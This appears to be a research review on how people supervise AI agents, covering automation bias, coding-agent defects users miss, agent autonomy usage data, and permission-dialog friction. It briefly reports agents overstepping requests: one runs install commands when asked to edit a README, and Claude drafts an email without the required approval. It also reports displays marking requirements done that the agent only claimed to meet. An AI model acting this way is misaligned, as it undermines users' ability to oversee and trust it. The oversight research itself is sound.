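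### What training, accountability and experience changed

Skitka's report also describes an experiment on ways to reduce these errors, with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. The experimenters told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they had to. They told a third group to check every instruction too, but also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid both. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

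Only the explanation of the errors made a difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.3 for those who were only required to check and 3.8 for those who were allowed to. But they missed just as many unannounced events as the other students. Neither working in pairs nor the word "Verify" reduced either kind of error.

These results are discouraging for permission dialogs that tell users to "review carefully before approving". The experimenters told two of the three groups that they must check, and half of the participants saw a reminder on the screen. Neither measure reduced errors, even though everyone could see the correct answer. Explaining the specific mistake helped, but participants who received the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that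 training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, because the explanation reduced the bias without eliminating it. The experiment lasted only one session, so it can't show how long the benefit would last.

Holding people accountable had a less certain effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots used to computerised "glass cockpit" displays fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some pilots they were accountable for their performance didn't significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Adding "You are responsible for this action" to a dialog would resemble the accountability the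 researchers imposed, which had no significant effect.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. We would expect this from Bainbridge's account, since watching a machine work gives people little practice at dealing with its failures.

The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues they had expected but that never appeared. Surveys in which people report how carefully they check permissions may be unreliable for the same reason. Someone who approved a command might sincerely remember reading a file name that wasn't there.

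### Following a robot in a simulated fire

People in these experiments had little time between the machine's mistakes to reconsider how they used it. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) tested whether people would stop relying on a robot after seeing it perform badly. A robot led each of 26 participants to a room, navigating poorly on the way for half of them. Minutes later, artificial smoke set off a fire alarm, and all 26 followed the robot when it offered to guide them out.

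In Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled a robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. In some sessions, the robot first led the participant into the wrong room and circled twice. When participants later opened the door, they saw smoke and the robot, which pointed towards an exit at the back of the building rather than the way they had come in, which had exit signs.

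All 13 people who had seen the robot navigate badly still followed it, but with a group that small, the true share who wouldn't follow could be as high as about 25%. Whether following was a mistake is also debatable. Smoke filled the hallway they had come through, and a robot that is bad at finding a meeting room might still be able to find a fire exit.

Following the robot is harder to defend as a sensible choice in the follow-up conditions. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit during the emergency, and some people still followed. According to R&D World, 37 of the whole project's 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Subtracting the main experiment leaves 11 of 16 who followed it in the follow-ups. Obvious mistakes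 during the emergency therefore deterred some people, but earlier mistakes hardly seemed to matter.

One objection is that participants may have assumed the experiment was safe and followed the robot to cooperate with the study, since university researchers don't usually put volunteers in a burning building. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers had told participants they were testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room. Anyone who thought the alarm was part of that test had a good reason to follow.

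Some evidence counts against this objection. Georgia Tech reports that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people didn't trust a robot that had made mistakes. If feeling safe were enough to make people follow a robot, they should have followed it in those simulations too. But a simulation also lacks the social pressure of a physical robot and its researchers nearby, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

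Later work also hasn't settled whether people would follow a robot in a real emergency. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people. About 95% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit, but they knew they were in a study with a robot. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cautions that researchers can't assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency. People also don't always follow robots. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which groups of people ran towards a different exit from the robot's, and most participants followed them.

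The robot results seem to conflict with the algorithm aversion described earlier, where people lost confidence in a forecasting model after seeing its errors. One difference is that the forecasters had plenty of time and could easily use their own judgement instead, while the people in the smoke had to act quickly in an unfamiliar building. Georgia Tech's researchers suggest that time pressure may have led people to treat the robot as an authority figure. A user on a deadline may also be more willing to overlook an agent's earlier mistakes when it asks for one more permission.

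### From following advice to granting access

Most of these experiments tested whether people followed a machine's advice or noticed its failures. They didn't test whether people would give a machine new powers, so their results apply most directly to users supervising an agent that already has access.

Omission errors have a particularly close parallel in the use of AI agents. When the aid gave no alert, Skitka's students assumed nothing was happening, and users may likewise assume that an agent will ask before it does anything important. They will be wrong whenever the product doesn't prompt for an action they expected to approve, as when Claude created an email draft without asking under the "Needs approval" setting.

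The findings on commission errors apply less well to AI agents. The students had instruments that were always right, so following the aid when it contradicted them was clearly a mistake. A user who sees a permission prompt rarely has anything as reliable to check it against. Some approvals that turn out badly may be reasonable decisions based on poor information, which better monitoring habits wouldn't prevent.

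A user who grants standing access also accepts the risk of every later action it allows, whereas a student who followed a wrong instruction got only one event wrong. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 500 actions causes harm is about 39%. None of the monitoring experiments measured whether people take this accumulated risk into account.

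*Piggybacking Robots* (2017) tested something closer to a decision about access. A robot outside a locked student dormitory asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so, but 10 of 14 groups did. When the robot was presented as a delivery agent for a fictional food company, 16 of 21 lone passers-by let it in. The samples are small, but a believable, unverified purpose seems to have made a large difference. People might likewise be more willing to grant an AI agent's request if it mentions a plausible task.

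The researchers called this overtrust, which they defined as an unfounded belief that the robot doesn't intend to deceive or carry risk. That definition doesn't fit everyone who helped, because 13 of the 15 individuals and groups who identified the robot as a possible bomb threat helped it anyway.

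## Do people overtrust today's AI agents?

Experiments from 2026 show that people often accept flawed work from AI agents and feel confident about it. It is harder to tell whether users also give agents too much freedom in everyday use, because the companies that run the agents can count approvals and interruptions but rarely learn what harm followed.

### Defects that nobody pointed out

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise a coding agent. Each person did six short tasks, such as adding up members' charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, the code had an error that made the automated checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, the code was wrong but passed the checks, which the researchers call a silent defect. Participants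 had to get a passing result before submitting, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

That confidence wasn't necessarily too high on average. If participants repaired every visible failure and didn't break any correct code, about 80% of all their final solutions were right. But their confidence lacked resolution, in Lee and See's sense, because it was barely higher for good work than for bad. In the first round of three tasks, it averaged 4.30 for silent defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they missed.

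People seemed to know when they had checked less. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But they didn't lower their confidence much when they had been less thorough.

Participants rated their confidence in the finished solution, which included their own checks and changes. A high rating could therefore reflect trust in the agent, in those checks or in themselves.

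### Where the checking stopped

Hardly anyone accepted the code without looking further. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that would reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
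| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest loss came at the second stage, where many people reran an example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for.

In the task about charges, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example or a test with a cancelled charge might not reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 people caught this defect. Only one of 12 caught another defect, which merged two back-to-back classes into a single booking.

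In five tasks, participants produced the evidence but didn't see what it meant, so many of them would look careful in a log of everything they opened, ran and asked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which even experienced developers took similar shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

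More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with catching defects. With 36 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but it does not support the idea that people learn to supervise agents well simply by using them.

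Feedback may have a larger effect. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round. After seeing which of their solutions had failed, they fixed 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they targeted their checks and interpreted the results better. Practice could explain some of this improvement. Participants' average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

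### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people more careful and that a single success was enough to undo this effect.

The numbers don't fit that explanation very well. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, participants fixed it 39% of the time. If extra caution had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. The 9% figure comes from 11 tasks done by only six people, so chance or a few weaker programmers could account for much of the drop. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive.

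The clearest behavioural sign of successful checking was time spent not typing, which made up 62.2% of the time on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 42.5% where they missed it. The successful tasks also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing in the successful tasks and 2.5 in the others, while the remaining time differed by less than a minute. Participants may have spent the time without typing reading and thinking. But someone who finds a defect also has more to think about, so the extra time may partly be a result of finding it, and making the other participants wait longer wouldn't necessarily have helped them.

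Some of the missed defects may reflect low effort more than misplaced trust. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and didn't seem worth more work. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom knowingly skipped checks and called it "more of a discipline problem." People who skip checks for these reasons may not overestimate the agent.

The experiment also used small tasks with planted errors, and a third of the tasks had a silent defect. If such defects are rarer in real work, the low-prevalence effect could make people even worse at noticing them. But people who know a project well may spot mistakes that a stranger would miss.

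### A clearer view of the agent's work

If people miss errors because the agent's work is hard to follow, a better display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows users a written log of its steps alongside screenshots.

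In the first study, participants used the unmodified agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

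The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps, 52% when shown a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the designs were used with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can choose sensible steps and still carry one out badly, for example by finding the right page and then reading a different price from the one it needed.

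For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the log, with links to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used the old display for four answers and the new one for the other four. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Old display | New display |
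|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when participants identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants accepted the same number of wrong answers with the new display as with the old one. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% entirely because they no longer rejected correct answers. They identified errors faster, but they also felt surer when they were wrong. The researchers suspect that the green check marks used to mark completed requirements contributed, since some appeared beside requirements the agent had only claimed to meet.

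With 12 people, all these effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, the one for the increase in confidence only just excludes it, and a useful improvement in accuracy is still possible. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of judging a display by how confident users feel after reading it.

### Delegating before seeing the answer

In both experiments, people judged finished work, but someone who turns on automatic approval decides before seeing what the agent will do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of decision in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents.

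In one part of the game, any player, human or AI, could interrupt a question to answer it. A wrong answer could lose the team points and bar it from answering that question again. Teams couldn't review an AI's answer before the AI gave it, but they could mute the AI for the rest of the game. One team asked to mute its AI after it answered a question about Christ with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence.

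Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on throughout. But the teams usually trusted the AIs for too long. Of the decisions to mute, 73% came too late, 18% came too early, and only 9% came at the best moment. The early decisions were off by about ten questions on average in a game of 20, a larger error than that of the late ones.

The 73% figure overstates how often teams overtrusted the AIs, because Gor and colleagues worked out the best moment to mute the AI knowing every answer it would give. A team with perfectly calibrated trust would still need to see some mistakes before muting an AI it knew nothing about, so it would often be late by this standard.

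In the other part of the game, the team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, and then gave its final answer. Overtrust was rare. According to the published figures, teams abandoned a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.5% of cases and failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.7%. But when one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt the other AI's correct suggestion 60.7% of the time. An AI's agreement can therefore make people trust it too much and the other AI too little.

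These were skilled quiz players who cared about winning and soon learned whether each answer was right. An agent's user often lacks both that skill and that quick feedback. A silent defect in the agent's work may not surface for months, and until then the task looks like another success.

### Trust carried over from another task

People also bring expectations from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or leave it to the AI, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

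Participants who thought the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate at the end of one task expected it to be about 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next, unrelated task. For example, if one person finished a task thinking the AI was right 80% of the time and another thought it was right 40% of the time, the first would start the next task expecting it to be about 12 points more accurate than the second would, using the lower estimate.

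People then corrected their expectations slowly. The researchers asked participants how a single right or wrong answer would change their estimate, and used their replies to calculate how far each result should move it under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule implied. Those who believed more strongly in the AI were also more likely to let it answer.

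Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict. Participants knew they were using the same AI, and a system that is good at one thing is often somewhat good at others, so some carryover is reasonable before there is any direct evidence. The problem is that it persists even after people see how the AI performs on the new task. Distrust carries over too, so a bad experience with grammar could make someone refuse help with a task the AI does well.

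This suggests that an agent's good record with code could make users more willing to give it access to their mailbox, where they may not see failures that would correct their impression of it. The experiment didn't test this, since a wrong answer could cost participants only part of a small bonus.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the best-known figures on how trust develops in real use. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% among new users.

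Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before Claude takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic considers evidence of "some form of active monitoring".

This is plausible because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so most turns are easy to watch. Only one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes, which is longer than Bainbridge thought people could stay attentive to a display where little happens. Some interruptions are clearly good supervision. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, a user asked an agent to update a README file, but it began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

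Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). They also interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), because they had all the help they needed (7%), or because they wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). Many interruptions therefore had little to do with catching mistakes.

A more basic difficulty is that the two trends may involve different sessions. Anthropic reports how often experienced users interrupt overall, but not how often they do it when automatic approval is on. Suppose that 40% of experienced users' turns happen with automatic approval. Two very different situations would produce the same overall figure:

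| Hypothetical situation | Interruptions with automatic approval | Interruptions without it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users watch closely after turning it on | 15% of turns | 5% of turns | 9% |
| Users mostly stop watching | 3% of turns | 13% of turns | 9% |

The first would support Anthropic's interpretation. In the second, the people who gave up approving would also have largely given up monitoring.

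Users who approve each action can also stop Claude by refusing a permission request. Anthropic doesn't report how refusals change with experience, so users could have intervened less overall even as interruptions rose. The company also says that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action.

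The experienced users were probably unusual, too. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

### Why usage figures can't settle it

Like the approval rate, the interruption rate doesn't measure how much harm users prevent. A rate of 9% could be too low for an agent that often goes wrong and needlessly high for one that almost never does.

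Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company presents this as users getting better results with less need to step in, yet it presents more interruptions among experienced users as a sign of active oversight. Both interpretations could be right, but if either a rise or a fall can be a good sign, the number of interventions alone is weak evidence of how well people supervise.

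Later data come closer to measuring outcomes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and used Claude to rate each user's expertise at the task. A typical prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions by users of at least intermediate expertise reached "verified success" 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. This suggests that experts are not delegating recklessly, since reckless delegation might be expected to lower their success rate.

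However, a session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests or saved code. The silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also passed their checks, so many of them could have counted as verified successes. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe what happens to the code afterwards. A session can also achieve its goal and still expose a password.

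Monitoring can also come too late to prevent an irreversible action, but such actions seem to be rare. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. Approving the other 99.2% automatically could be reasonable, as long as something still stops the agent before the irreversible ones.

A direct test would plant simulated harmful actions in experienced users' sessions, turn automatic approval on or off at random, and record how many of the actions users stopped in time. Removing the approval prompts might make little difference, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But if users also stopped watching the agent, they would catch even fewer harmful actions.

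## Does a pause before confirming improve the decision?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that developers should build "strategic points of friction" into agents, meaning moments when the user has to slow down. Whether this helps depends on what the user does during the pause. The table shows four kinds of pause for the assistant that requests full access to a mailbox to list travel receipts.

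| Pause | Example | How it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | The user stops to read before clicking "Allow" | The user has noticed something worth checking |
| Timed delay | "Allow" stays grey for five seconds | A reflexive click does nothing, so the user may read the request |
| Required action | "Allow" works only after the user types "send and delete" | It is hard to type words without looking at them |
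| Required judgment | The user selects what the task needs before seeing what the assistant requests | The user has an answer of their own to compare with the request |

A designer can impose any of these except the voluntary pause.

### The first time someone sees the dialog

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested timed delays and required actions on people who thought they were reviewing online games. The researchers secretly ran one of the game websites, which showed what looked like a Windows dialog for installing a plug-in. The dialog listed the publisher as either "Microsoft" or the suspicious "Miicr0s0ft". In a second experiment, the dialog asked for permission to use either a website cookie or all the files and folders on the computer.

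Each person saw only one dialog. Some versions disabled the risky button until a few seconds had passed or the person had done something, but people could always refuse immediately. The rates below come from the paper's counts, and d' measures how well people told suspicious requests from harmless ones.

| Dialog | Refused suspicious request | Refused harmless request | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation: ordinary | 39% | 37% | 0.1 |
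| Installation: moving highlight | 57% | 30% | 0.7 |
| Installation: moving highlight and 5-second delay | 69% | 40% | 0.7 |
| Installation: retype the publisher's name | 68% | 40% | 0.7 |
| Permission: ordinary | 49% | 43% | 0.2 |
| Permission: moving highlight and 5-second delay | 73% | 64% | 0.3 |
| Permission: moving highlight and 10-second delay | 81% | 76% | 0.2 |
| Permission: retype the permission | 93% | 77% | 0.7 |

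People who saw the ordinary installation dialog hardly distinguished between the two publishers. A yellow highlight that moved towards the publisher's name helped considerably. Adding a delay to the highlight raised refusals of both publishers by 10 or 11 percentage points, so people became more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

The delay got more people to read the name. Among people who installed the suspicious plug-in, 80% of those who had seen only the highlight couldn't identify its publisher afterwards, compared with 47% of those who had also had to wait. But reading the name didn't always stop them. Of the 96 people who had to retype it, 31 still installed the plug-in, and 23 of those 31 could identify the publisher afterwards. In pilot tests, people who noticed the misspelling and installed anyway often said their antivirus software made them feel safe. Similarly,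 a user could type "send and delete" and still assume the assistant needs those powers to list receipts.

The permission dialog is closer to what users of AI agents see, and delays had worse results there. People who had to wait refused the cookie almost as often as they refused access to all their files. Retyping looks better, but each group that saw a modified permission dialog had only 28 to 37 people. Only retyping made a statistically significant difference compared with the ordinary dialog, and only when the researchers excluded people who had knowingly granted the suspicious permission.

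Making people click "OK" on a reminder to look at the publisher was less effective than the other forced pauses. 55% still installed the suspicious plug-in, compared with 61% who saw the ordinary dialog. An "Are you sure?" box would probably do no better, since it doesn't direct attention to anything specific.

### After many repetitions

A pause that works once may stop working when people get used to it. In a third experiment, 872 people answered as many copies of a dialog as they could. At first, only the "Yes" button worked. After two and a half minutes, or after 22 dialogs in some groups, the "No" button also worked, and a line of text told people to press it to finish early.

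Of those who saw the ordinary dialog, 14% did so at the first opportunity, compared with 59% of those who saw a moving highlight and had to wait, 58% of those who had to swipe the mouse across the text, and nearly three quarters of those who had to retype it. A plain yellow background had done almost as well as the moving highlight in the installation experiment, but here it reached at most 20%, so colour alone seems to lose its effect quickly.

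Bravo-Lillo and colleagues note that this comparison may be flawed, because people annoyed by a disabled "Yes" button may have been more inclined to try "No" whether or not they had read the instruction.

The experiment also couldn't show how much attention had faded, because everyone had seen many dialogs before the text changed. *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, therefore varied the number of repetitions. With the ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third of its initial level. Some modified dialogs also became less effective, but the two that made people interact with the text by swiping or typing did not.

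In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated the test with the ordinary and swipe dialogs. The table shows the share of people who followed the new instruction the first time it appeared.

| Dialogs seen before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

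Swiping helped in both studies, but in the 2019 study its success rate fell from 55% to 37%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that requiring an action limits habituation is therefore weaker than the 2014 results suggest, at least for swiping; Busse and colleagues didn't retest typing. Both studies also fit all the repetitions into a few minutes, whereas someone who uses an agent every day might answer thousands of prompts over a year.

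People in those experiments lost little by answering wrongly. In another experiment, with 1,236 people, Busse and colleagues told participants to open messages signed by the University of Bonn and reject those signed "Unknown". Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct message they opened, up to 50 cents, but lost everything they had earned if they opened one they should have rejected. Having money at stake lowered the rate of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. Swiping made no clear difference when people had seen only one dialog, but lowered the rate by about 18 points after they had seen 20.

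People who lost more money the first time were also slightly more careful afterwards, but users of agents often don't get such quick feedback.

### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

Another way to slow people down is to make them think about the problem before they see the machine's answer. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and a time-out before a diagnosis. They are meant to interrupt quick, habitual judgments and get people to reason more carefully.

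*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after waiting 30 seconds, after clicking a button, or after making a first choice, which they could then revise.

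When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the loss in accuracy caused by the bad advice.

The forcing designs didn't improve overall performance. People identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that people's success rate when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The designs seem to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad.

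The effect on how much people liked the system was less clear than the paper's summary suggests. People found the forcing designs more complex, but their average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were not significantly lower. Only people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy mental effort, gave significantly lower ratings. This group also seemed to benefit most. When the AI was wrong, they followed it 57% of the time with the forcing designs, down from 77%. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which could have been chance.

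Declines of 20 and 13 points are fairly similar in groups this small, so they aren't strong evidence of unequal benefit. On a stricter measure, which also required choosing the best replacement, only the people who enjoy mental effort improved significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy it less might accept stricter designs and benefit from them, but didn't test this.

The participants could study the meal while they waited, but a user facing a permission prompt often has little to study until the agent makes its request. A closer equivalent would ask the user what access the assistant should need to list receipts, then show that the assistant has also requested permission to send and delete mail. A user who had selected only "read" would have a good chance of noticing the mismatch. However, many users don't know which permissions a task needs, particularly in programming,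 so their answers could be a poor guide.

### Before, during or after the task?

Even a well-designed pause can come at the wrong time. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared involving people before and during an agent's work. The agent planned and carried out six simulated tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. One group of the 248 participants could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action as it came up, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

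Neither kind of involvement made people's trust better calibrated. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one, and in all four groups it was calibrated about half the time. Participants did well on the three tasks with good plans, but on the others only 3% to 27% of answers were correct, depending on the task and group. People seem to have trusted nearly every plan, perhaps because even the flawed ones were clearly organised. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

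Editing tended to make good plans worse. In a task about setting alarms, 89% to 95% of people got the right result if they couldn't edit the plan, but only 75% to 82% did if they could. Editing helped with one flawed plan, which combined two currency transactions in a single step and caused the agent to miss one, but at most 13% of the people who could edit that plan got the right result.

Getting involved while the agent worked helped somewhat more. In a task about planning a trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who reviewed each action got the right result 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who didn't. This was the only task where reviewing actions significantly improved the result.

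Participants who were more involved also reported more mental effort and less confidence. Their trust was no better calibrated, though lower confidence might have been useful if it had been concentrated on flawed plans. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are out of date. A better model may produce fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws could be even harder to spot.

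In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared checks during a task with a single check at the end. They treated confirmation as a scheduling problem, in which frequent checks waste the user's time but an early mistake can spoil many later steps if the user checks too rarely.

In their model, a user who finds a mistake goes back to the last confirmed step, looks for the first error, corrects it, and waits while the agent redoes the work. Suppose the agent has taken n steps since the last check and gets each one right with probability a. Leaving out the time needed to explain the correction, which doesn't affect the best schedule, one check costs on average:

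C + Σ aᵐ⁻¹ × (1 − a) × [m × D + (n − m + 1) × R]

The sum runs over every step m that could contain the first error. C is the time to confirm the result, D is the time to inspect one step, and R is the time to redo one step. The full model adds the expected time for the rest of the task, then works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total.

In one eight-step shopping task in the experiment, the agent got each step right 87.5% of the time and took 20 seconds to redo a step. With a single check at the end, an average of 3.4 steps would need redoing. An extra check halfway would reduce this to about 2.2, ignoring new mistakes during the redo, and save about 24 seconds of redoing. If the agent got 99% of steps right, the extra check would save only about three seconds, probably less than the check would take. The best choice of when to check therefore depends heavily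 on how reliable the agent is.

In the experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Thirty-nine people (81%) preferred checks during the task, seven preferred one at the end, and two had no preference. The extra checks reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added about 4.5% when it came late.

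These results favour checking early, but six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. With a more reliable agent, people might find the same checks tedious. The model also assumes that users always recognise a mistake when they check, but the evidence on habituation gives good reason to doubt this. It measures the harm from an error by the time spent redoing work, but redoing work can't reverse the leak of a password. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

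What the user is doing when a request appears may also matter. Pindrop reported a talk in which Anthony Vance said that people ignored security messages less when the messages appeared at a natural break, such as the end of a video. An agent's request may instead arrive while the user is writing an email.

### Does more time mean more care?

People who take longer often check better, as in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, but that correlation doesn't show that an imposed wait would help.

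Experiments that assign pauses at random are better evidence. In the permission experiment, increasing the delay from five seconds to ten led people to refuse more requests of both kinds but didn't make them noticeably better at telling the two apart. People may have given up on the game because they were tired of waiting, or taken the delay as a sign of danger. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment worked about as well as the other forcing designs, but those participants had a problem to work on while they waited.

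Someone who waits for an "Allow" button to become active can look at another window. None of these studies tracked people's eyes during an imposed delay, so they can't show how often this happened. Requiring an action reduces the problem because the user has to return to the text, but the action can become automatic. In the 2019 replication, people spent a median of 32 seconds on their first swipe dialog and under five seconds after 20 dialogs. Much of the early time probably went into learning the gesture rather than considering the decision.

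People can also check well in less time, and a brief review of a small change may be more useful than a long review of a confusing log. When Zhou and colleagues added checks during the task, the average time per confirmation fell by 38% because people had fewer steps to review each time.

### What the pause costs

After 20 repetitions in the replication, the median response took 4.7 seconds with the swipe dialog and 2.0 seconds with the ordinary one. For someone who answers 100 prompts a day, the extra 2.7 seconds would add up to about four and a half minutes. The invented costs used earlier were an expected loss of $5 per prompt and $100 per hour of time. At those costs, the extra time would be worthwhile if swiping raised the catch rate by at least 1.5 percentage points, as long as people didn't refuse more harmless requests.

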